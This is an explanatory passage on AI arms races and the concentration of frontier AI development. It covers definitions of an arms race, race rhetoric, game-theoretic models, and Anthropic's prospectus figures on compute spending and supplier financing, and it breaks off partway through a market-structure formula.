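# AI arms races and the concentration of frontier development among a few well-resourced developers

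## What do "AI race" and "concentration" mean?

An AI race is a competition in which developers of artificial intelligence gain by reaching a capability before their rivals. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold the most capable AI models, the computing power behind them or the revenue from them. The two are linked because racing is expensive, and if only a few firms can afford to compete, much depends on how those firms behave.

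A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a firm or state body that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. During training, the developer's computers run vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its performance improves. During inference, the developer runs the trained model for users. Both stages need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Some developers publish a model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that other people can run and modify if they have the hardware.

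A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, and much of that money is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover if the project fails or it leaves the business. Money spent on electricity to train a disappointing model is lost, but chips and buildings are only partly sunk costs because their owner can rent or sell them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes large upfront investments followed by small costs per query, so that the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. This is an economy of scale. In a hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per user if ten million people use it and $1 per user if a billion do, excluding the cost of answering their queries.

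There are also economies of scope, which are savings from using one asset in several lines of business. The same model, with minor changes, can plan a holiday or check computer code. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) concluded that, because of both kinds of saving, the market for the most advanced models would probably have few firms. This forecast was based on theory, and one of its premises has since weakened a little because "reasoning" models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, do more computing at the inference stage, so each answer costs more to produce.

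### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests. The most ordinary is the contest for customers. Several firms can do well in it at once, and a late entrant with a cheaper product can still make sales. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in this contest. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead in this market is fragile because users switch between models for cost and convenience, and because AI products have few network effects (a network effect makes a product more useful as more people join, as with telephones). They grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether any firm will find lasting protection from competitors.

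Some of the same firms are also trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI development to a winner-takes-all contest, in which the first to succeed gains nearly all the reward. The usual argument for this view is that self-improvement could turn a small lead into an enormous one if each AI system can help build a better successor.

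Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns to research usually diminish, chips and electricity would still limit the leader, and a rival whose system began improving itself a little later would catch up. They also note that knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, yet the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. This is good evidence about how long a firm can keep a technique secret, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the winner-takes-all argument concerns systems that build their own successors, which o1 did not do.

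The remaining contest is between states, above all the United States and China, for strategic advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Whether there is a race to be won depends on what a state would gain by getting there first. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the atomic bomb first, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. Arbel and Tokson think that military AI has no finish line. In their view, a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. States also compete to spread AI through manufacturing,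 logistics, healthcare and finance, a slower process that *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts as a separate race.

These contests share money and people. A firm may sell chatbots to pay for an AGI project, and a government may regard that project as a national asset. But evidence about one contest does not apply to another. For example, how easily customers switch chatbots has little bearing on whether a state could turn AGI into dominance.

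### Is any of them an arms race?

Only the contest between states could count as an arms race. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested it against a definition that Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, published in 1979. Wallace required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by rivalry rather than domestic politics. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25.

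The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparability and interdependence, but they fail the one about spending. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

Those figures are old, and military spending on AI has grown. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That growth of roughly 31 per cent a year is well above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to total military spending, and an extra $1 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. The $800 million and the earlier $5 billion evidently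 count different things, which shows how hard it is to measure military AI spending. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the department's budget and described the American contest with China as an "adoption competition". Private investment is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons.

So "arms race" in the strict sense does not fit, at least on the available spending figures. *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'?* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) makes a case for using the term anyway, because general-purpose technologies have long-term consequences for security as well as the economy, which set this rivalry apart from plain commercial competition. That seems a good reason to take the rivalry seriously, but a weaker one for calling it an arms race.

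Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI could make the dilemma worse because AI capability is harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races do not reliably cause war. Much depends on the underlying rivalry, on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the states are responding to each other or modernising in parallel.

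### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of an AI race as a danger separate from racing itself. They worried that race language encourages the behaviour it describes, with developers cutting corners on safety and states moving closer to conflict. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as firms competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI.

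One government announces that it is in an AI race and spends accordingly. Another takes the spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more, which gives the first government the proof of a race that it lacked at the start. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

Race language is also used in domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it as a political tool against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. Transformer gives other examples. When California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025,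 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy. The strategy opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The Shanghai remark illustrates the mechanism, but it is one person's testimony. The Transformer article isn't independent support for the 2018 objection, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind it. Causation could also run the other way. CSET's *Mainframes*, a Georgetown University study of how people talk about AI, treats rhetoric as an indicator of elite opinion, and on that view race talk would spread because leaders had already become more competitive. There is strong evidence that people use race language to win policy arguments, but it is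 much harder to say how much additional racing that language has caused.

### Why rivals may race when neither wants to

Three ideas from economics help describe the problem more precisely. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. For example, if everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down loses the view, so everyone keeps standing, even though they would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat.

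*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that advocates of racing see the choice each state faces as part of a strategic game. The standard version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state most prefers to race while its rival holds back, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and least prefers to hold back alone. Racing gives each state a better result whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

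The conclusion depends entirely on that ranking, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. If a government thinks that rushing to AGI is dangerous enough, it may prefer mutual restraint even to racing unopposed. Mutual restraint then becomes a Nash equilibrium as well, and each government needs confidence that the other will hold back. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the related point that people visibly racing does not prove that racing is good for them. It imagines champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

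In an all-pay contest, every entrant pays for its own effort, but only the winner takes the main prize. In an architectural design competition, for example, all the entrants pay for their own drawings and one gets the commission. The race to AGI is similar if training costs are sunk and coming second is worth little. The contest for customers is much less similar, because a runner-up with a good model can still earn revenue from it. That revenue is an intermediate prize, a reward for an advanced result that falls short of winning the race.

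An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. A driver who speeds down a residential street saves a few minutes, while pedestrians bear much of the danger. In AI, a hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a precedent in which criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed, putting Americans and people elsewhere at risk. A developer that ignores harm to others will go faster than it would if it had to bear all the harm itself. One possible remedy is a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once.

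### Concentrated where?

Concentration can occur in models, compute, chips and capital, and a market can be open in one of these and closed in another. Concentration in models depends on how many organisations can produce one at the frontier. In compute it depends on who owns the data centres, in chips on who designs and manufactures them, and in capital on who can finance frontier development.

Concentration can differ from one level to another, as open-weight models show. Anyone may download one, but somebody has to supply the computers that run it, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* notes that companies offering open models often make their money by doing so. Many models could therefore depend on a few data-centre owners. Arbel and Tokson observe that knowledge about models leaks through published papers, through researchers who change employers and through distillation,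 the practice of training one model on another's outputs. By contrast, leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for manufacturing advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, huge investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

Concentration is easiest to overlook at the level of capital. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer, so counting the two as separate competitors misses a large financial tie between them. Distinguishing between levels also matters for policy, because splitting a developer in two would add a model maker without changing the supply of chips.

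Better definitions cannot remove the tradeoff between having few developers and having many. Fewer developers may be easier to restrain, since a regulator can watch three firms more closely than thirty, and an agreement would need fewer parties. But each of the three then holds more power over its customers, and possibly over the government that is supposed to restrain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) expresses the hope that developers will guard the knowledge behind dangerous capabilities as closely as states guard nuclear secrets, and that strong checks and balances will apply to whoever controls AI. But secrecy keeps that knowledge among a few developers, and the checks then have to restrain the developers with the most money and the best technology to resist them. Admitting more developers spreads the power out, but it also gives more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

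## What does frontier development cost, and who can pay?

The debate over whether there should be few developers or many starts from the claim that hardly anyone can afford frontier development. Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that published no accounts, so the figures came from journalists with anonymous sources, remarks by executives, and researchers who inferred costs from public information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public, provided much better evidence in October 2026.

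Outside auditors check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but normally not the accounts for part of a year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion is therefore audited, while its 2026 figures are the company's own, although investors can sue if they are misleading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, so outsiders still rely on company statements and the press for information about its costs.

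### What the money buys

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, is the most often quoted cost but only a small part of the total. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

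Epoch AI reached the 10 per cent figure by combining press reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of what each released model would have cost to train at cloud prices. Both inputs are shaky. In a separate article, Epoch AI used reported figures for 2024 that add up to $4 billion rather than $5 billion, and warned that they were quite uncertain. The final training runs would be about 12 per cent of that lower total, which hardly changes the conclusion.

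Experiments are expensive because nobody knows in advance which design will work. Suppose a developer tries twenty designs at $25 million each before a final run that costs $500 million. It has spent $1 billion before it has a model to sell, and then it has to start on the next one. A rival that learned which design had worked could skip the other nineteen, which is one reason matching an older model costs much less than building the first of its kind.

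Anthropic's accounts give more recent figures for total costs, including the cost of serving customers. The first three rows of the table below are the company's own figures, and the last two are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
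| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

By one estimate, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026 went on training, research and employees' own use of Claude, the company's family of models. The estimate includes both final training runs and experiments, so it can't be used to check the 10 per cent figure for OpenAI. The financial pressure comes from this compute rather than from the compute used to serve customers. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic kept about 85 cents after paying for the compute that served its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude. A developer with those margins could make a large profit by cancelling its next model, at least until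 its customers switched to a better one.

Staff are expensive too, but compute costs far more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue over the latest twelve months at $6.6 million per employee. Total revenue over that period was roughly $35 billion, which implies a workforce of a little over 5,000. At an illustrative $1 million per employee a year, staff would cost about $5 billion. Share grants could push the real figure well above that, but Anthropic's compute bill is now running at close to $40 billion a year.

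Data is the hardest cost to isolate. Developers license some data and pay specialists to write and grade examples. They also generate some with their own models, so their compute spending includes part of the cost of data.

### How fast the bill is growing

Researchers found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if the largest run today costs $100 million, the largest would cost $240 million in one year, $576 million in two and nearly $1.4 billion in three.

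Final training runs have not followed that trend smoothly since. OpenAI had raised its training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the growth to resume once developers had more compute relative to the size of their runs.

Total spending on compute has kept rising. Josh You put the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the first half of that year. Three more years of fourfold growth would multiply its spending by 64, to about $2.5 trillion a year. That is more than double what the five largest American cloud and technology companies may together invest in 2027, so this growth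 rate almost certainly has to fall.

The same quarter showed how costly a shortage can be. Anthropic had more demand than its long-term contracts could supply, so it bought compute at short notice, which typically costs more per unit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links these purchases to the company's return to an operating loss, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue was $17 billion, so the loss was only about 3 per cent of it. (Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months, $104 billion, looks far worse, but about $94 billion of that is an accounting charge that arose because its own valuation went up.)

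Developers plan to spend much more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *The Information* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had secured $517 billion of compute deals. In *AI*, a newsletter post about that report, Parekh (2026) compared that sum with a $750 billion plan at OpenAI. This longer-term plan is less certain than OpenAI's 2026 commitment, and no filing yet confirms the $750 billion figure.

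Anthropic's total has since grown. In a filing on 10 November, the company disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the spending stretches as far as 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, or somewhat over $100 billion a year. The company also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, which are not part of the main total, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

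A developer that rents chips avoids the risk of owning hardware that loses value, but it can still owe money for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic, for example, has to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft large minimum sums even if demand disappoints. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt the company.

So far, though, Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it reached the frontier for a net outlay of about $10 billion. Customers paid for much of the rest, and Anthropic has only recently committed to its largest expenses, most of which are not yet due.

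### The cloud companies' investment

Other companies build most of the data centres that developers use. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips), according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. That was 118 per cent more than a year earlier and nearly as much as they spent in all of 2024. The cloud companies' spending had also risen sharply within the year, from $156.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

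Amazon expects to invest roughly $220 billion in 2026 as a whole, Alphabet (Google's parent) $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $140 billion. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS that relays Reuters, gives the companies' plans in kronor, converted here at about 10.1 to the dollar. Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

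Capital expenditure by the five companies equalled 2.3 per cent of US GDP over the first nine months of 2026, although they spent some of it abroad. Understanding AI finds this spending much bigger than that of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or the broadband boom of the 1990s. The closest match is the building of the railways after the Civil War.

Only part of this spending goes to frontier models. The cloud companies also run search engines, advertising systems and other firms' software, and Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. The price of one large site is a better guide to what a developer needs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so nearly all the money is needed before the site starts running. The world's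 largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok models.

### Who puts up the money

For years the cloud companies paid for their data centres with profits from older businesses, but those profits are no longer enough. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now all invest more than their operations bring in, Google for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Microsoft still spends less than it takes in. The other four have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares, and Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in October 2026.

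OpenAI and Anthropic never had an older business to draw on, so both have relied on outside money. Anthropic was still raising it in November 2026, when it offered stock to the public at $70 to $78 a share. It expected that offering and a separate $26 billion sale to business partners to bring in about $84.6 billion after fees, enough to cover its fixed commitments for roughly the next fourteen months.

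Lenders supply another large part, often through loans to companies other than the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo, a private investment firm, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created solely for the deal. That company buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom supplies, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold, and it has promised to cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to about $29 billion.

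Broadcom's promise makes the loan cheaper. Most of the debt it backs, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion it does not back pays 8.5 per cent. The lower rate saves $660 million a year. The promise accounts for at most that much, because the lenders who accept the lower rate are also repaid first, which reduces the interest they require.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, a cloud firm that will supply Anthropic. Google has agreed to bear part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

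Epoch AI concludes from these deals that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the building programme, yet lenders committed nearly $50 billion. This is good evidence that a developer can borrow far beyond its current income, although lenders relied on Anthropic's credit without Broadcom's support for only 13 per cent of the chip loan. A newcomer with no chip maker or cloud company behind it would probably be able to borrow less, and at a higher cost.

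### Circular financing

Critics call some of these arrangements circular because a company invests in a developer and gets the money back as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in the developer, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If people later pay for what the developer makes with the chips, the deal was an ordinary investment in a customer. If they don't, the sales were poor evidence of demand, and the chip maker loses the developer's orders at the same time as its stake loses value.

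Anthropic's main suppliers have several such ties to it. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times and Observer.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year leases | Guarantees to lenders; convertible notes; part of the $26 billion share sale |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | About $23 billion invested and $20 billion more promised, subject to targets; part of the share sale |
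| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | About $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more promised, with conditions |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Part of the share sale |

Amazon and Google have invested about $41 billion in Anthropic and may add $35 billion. Even if all $76 billion went back to them, it would cover only about a third of the $224.5 billion minimum that Anthropic owes them. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Customer revenue also depends partly on the suppliers, since 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also build or sell competing models.

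Broadcom's arrangement comes closest to the critics' description. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its quarterly lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Broadcom would in effect be lending Anthropic the money to lease its chips. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of reporting by Fortune, the interest rate is normally 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price, so that $1 billion of notes would buy nearly $1.2 billion of shares. Anthropic's existing shareholders would therefore lose the most when the company was already short of revenue.

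Guarantees can also hide how much depends on one developer. Broadcom backs a further $63 billion deal, announced in October 2026, under which another new company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $15 billion, for example, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability under this deal is about $43 billion, on top of the $29 billion under the earlier one.

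Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that supplier guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The equipment's resale value is a particular weakness. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would also have to sell the chips when few buyers wanted them.

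### Who owns the compute?

Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI still has a large supply of compute, which Epoch AI estimated at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI at that point, and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, was probably fifth, behind Meta.

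That ranking is a poor guide to who controls the machines. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once it is all running. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic could then drop capacity it doesn't need, but a direct competitor could also take back compute that Anthropic depends on.

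It is harder to trace which country's firms own AI compute than where it is located. Epoch AI estimates that more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the share is growing. China is the closest rival, but Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This compares only two sites, not the countries' total compute, and American export controls on chips account for part of the gap. China's six leading developers also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them less AI income to spend on their next models.

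## Why would high costs leave only a few developers?

High costs would leave only a few frontier developers if the rewards could not cover the costs of many at once. If the rewards were large enough, investors could fund twenty developers as readily as three. Economists have proposed several explanations for why the rewards would fall short, and they disagree about whether the likely number of developers is one, a handful, or a number that changes as the market grows.

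### A contest that only one team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) describe the race to AGI as an all-pay contest. In their simplest version, two teams each decide once how much to invest, and the team that wins the race receives a prize worth 1. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i's chance of winning is

pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the ceiling on the team's chance of success, which depends on its technology and know-how, and bᵢ measures how difficult the research is. A team without a rival reaches half its ceiling by investing bᵢ. For example, a lone team with a ceiling of 0.5 and a difficulty of 2 has a 25 per cent chance of success if it invests 2, 40 per cent if it invests 8 and 45 per cent if it invests 18. Each extra unit of investment raises the chance by less than the one before. A rival's investment lowers the chance further because it increases the denominator.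 The two teams' chances need not add up to 1, since both may fail.

Each unit of investment costs the team cᵢ. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team tries to maximise its chance of winning, on condition that it does not lose money on average. Because the prize is worth 1, the team's expected gain equals pᵢ, and the condition is that pᵢ must be at least cᵢxᵢ. Dividing both sides by xᵢ and rearranging gives

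xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

The right-hand side is team i's competition coefficient, ρᵢ, which is the largest combined investment by both teams at which team i still breaks even. More investment always raises a team's chance of winning, so the team keeps investing until the total reaches its coefficient. If its rival's investment alone already reaches that level, the team invests nothing.

Suppose team 1 has a ceiling of 0.5 and team 2 a ceiling of 0.4, and both have a unit cost of 0.05 and a difficulty of 2. Team 1's coefficient is 0.5/0.05 − 2 = 8, and team 2's is 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6. If they start by investing 5 and 3, the total of 8 is above team 2's limit of 6, so team 2 cuts back to 1. Team 1 can then raise its investment to 7, which alone exceeds team 2's limit, so team 2 drops out and team 1 goes up to 8. Team 2 has no reason to come back, because each unit would cost it 0.05 and add at most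 0.04 to its chance of winning. The contest's only Nash equilibrium is for team 1 to invest 8 and team 2 to invest nothing.

Team 1 wins with probability 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.40 and pays 0.05 × 8 = 0.40, so it spends its whole expected gain. If AGI were worth $1 trillion to the winner, team 1 would spend $400 billion on a 40 per cent chance of getting it, with a 60 per cent chance of losing the full $400 billion.

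Taken strictly, then, the contest predicts exactly one developer, unless several teams tie for the highest coefficient. In a tie, the equations fix the teams' total investment but not how they divide it. Two teams with coefficients of 8 might invest 4 each, or 7 and 1, or 8 and nothing. Even a 1 per cent rise in one team's unit cost would break the tie, because its coefficient would fall to about 7.9 and it would leave the race.

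Naudé and Dimitri concluded more loosely that the number of teams would probably never be very large, and they estimated that there were about half a dozen serious contenders. That estimate is their judgement and does not follow from the equations. They supported it with US patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated. Patent applications are weak evidence about who can build AGI, as OpenAI's absence from the list suggests.

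Team 2 stays out because it is the weaker team, not because costs are high. The teams' coefficients fall to 3 and 2 if the unit cost doubles for both, and rise to 18 and 14 if it halves, but team 1 is the only investor in every case. The level of costs does determine how much team 1 invests and whether anyone competes at all. In this example, nobody would at a unit cost of 0.25 or more.

### How far does the result depend on its assumptions?

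The teams' objective matters most. Suppose team 1 now maximises its expected profit, while team 2 still maximises its chance of winning. Team 1 stops investing once another unit would cost more than it adds to the expected gain, which happens at

x₁ = √((a₁/c₁)(b₁ + x₂)) − (b₁ + x₂)

Team 2 still invests until the total reaches 6. Both rules hold only if team 1 invests 1.6 and team 2 invests 4.4, so both enter. Team 1 has a 10 per cent chance of winning and an expected profit of 0.02. Team 2 has a 22 per cent chance, even though it is weaker, because team 1 no longer invests enough to keep it out.

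If both teams maximise profit, as ordinary firms do, the same method gives investments of about 2.4 and 1.5, and both expect to make money. Any number of equally capable profit-maximisers could enter, since the contest has no fixed entry fee and each team can always invest a little less. The prediction of a single developer therefore no longer holds.

The one-developer result assumes that developers will accept an expected profit of zero, which is debatable. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the AI market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought that OpenAI was not acting solely to maximise profit. Its original structure capped investors' returns, reportedly at 100 times the stake for Microsoft's first $1 billion, and everything above the caps was to go to a non-profit. But in October 2024 OpenAI committed to a new structure in which the non-profit would hold only a minority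 stake. Anthropic has since offered its shares to the public, and public shareholders are unlikely to accept an expected profit of zero for long. This assumption becomes less plausible as developers come to rely on such investors.

The contest also happens only once, and each team knows exactly how strong the other is. A real team may overrate itself. If team 2 wrongly believed its ceiling was 0.5, it would think the teams were tied and might well enter. Positions also change over time. If team 2's unit cost fell below 0.04, its coefficient would rise above 8, and team 1 would leave instead. If the contest were repeated, it would produce a succession of lone developers, each giving up as soon as another overtook it. Real developers have a reason to stay after losing a round, because they keep their staff, chips and experience for the next one. But a winner may start the next round with better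 technology, making its lead harder to overcome.

In the basic contest, a loser earns nothing, whereas real developers sell their models along the way. Naudé and Dimitri add an intermediate prize, but even then only the team with the best coefficient invests. Whether sales revenue would lead a second team to invest depends on what determines it. Suppose every unit of investment brings in 0.02 of revenue. The net unit cost then falls to 0.03 for both teams, and their coefficients rise to about 14.7 and 11.3, but team 2 still doesn't invest.

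Now suppose that each team earns 0.05 from an established business, whatever it invests in the race, and is willing to spend that money on its chance of winning. Both teams enter, investing about 6.7 and 3.1. Team 2 expects to lose 0.05 on the race and covers the loss from its other income. Google could similarly cover losses with its profits from search. A rich backer has the same effect. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

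The contest also leaves out copying. If team 2 could quickly copy everything team 1 learned, both teams would have a ceiling of 0.5 and a coefficient of 8, and both could take part. But copying also reduces what the winner can charge. If it halved the value of the prize, the coefficients would drop from 8 to 3, and the two teams together would invest less than half as much.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that copying has already destroyed the developers' advantage. It says open-weight models push prices towards marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more request, while developers still have enormous fixed costs. Anthropic's accounts do not fit that description well. Serving paying customers cost it 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 15 cents a year later. At least one frontier developer can therefore still charge far more than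 marginal cost, presumably because many customers will pay for something better than open-weight models.

### Costs that grow with the market

Naudé and Dimitri model a contest for a prize and leave out customers. Industrial economists usually start with the market and ask how many firms it can support. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) distinguishes exogenous sunk costs, which technology determines, from endogenous ones, which firms choose. The cost of a cement plant is mainly exogenous, because a cement maker has to build a plant of a certain size to start production. A drinks company largely chooses how much to spend on advertising, as a drug company does with research, so these costs are mainly endogenous.

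When sunk costs are exogenous, a larger market has room for more firms. In a standard textbook case, in which identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce and customers' total spending is fixed, the number of firms is

N = √(S/F)

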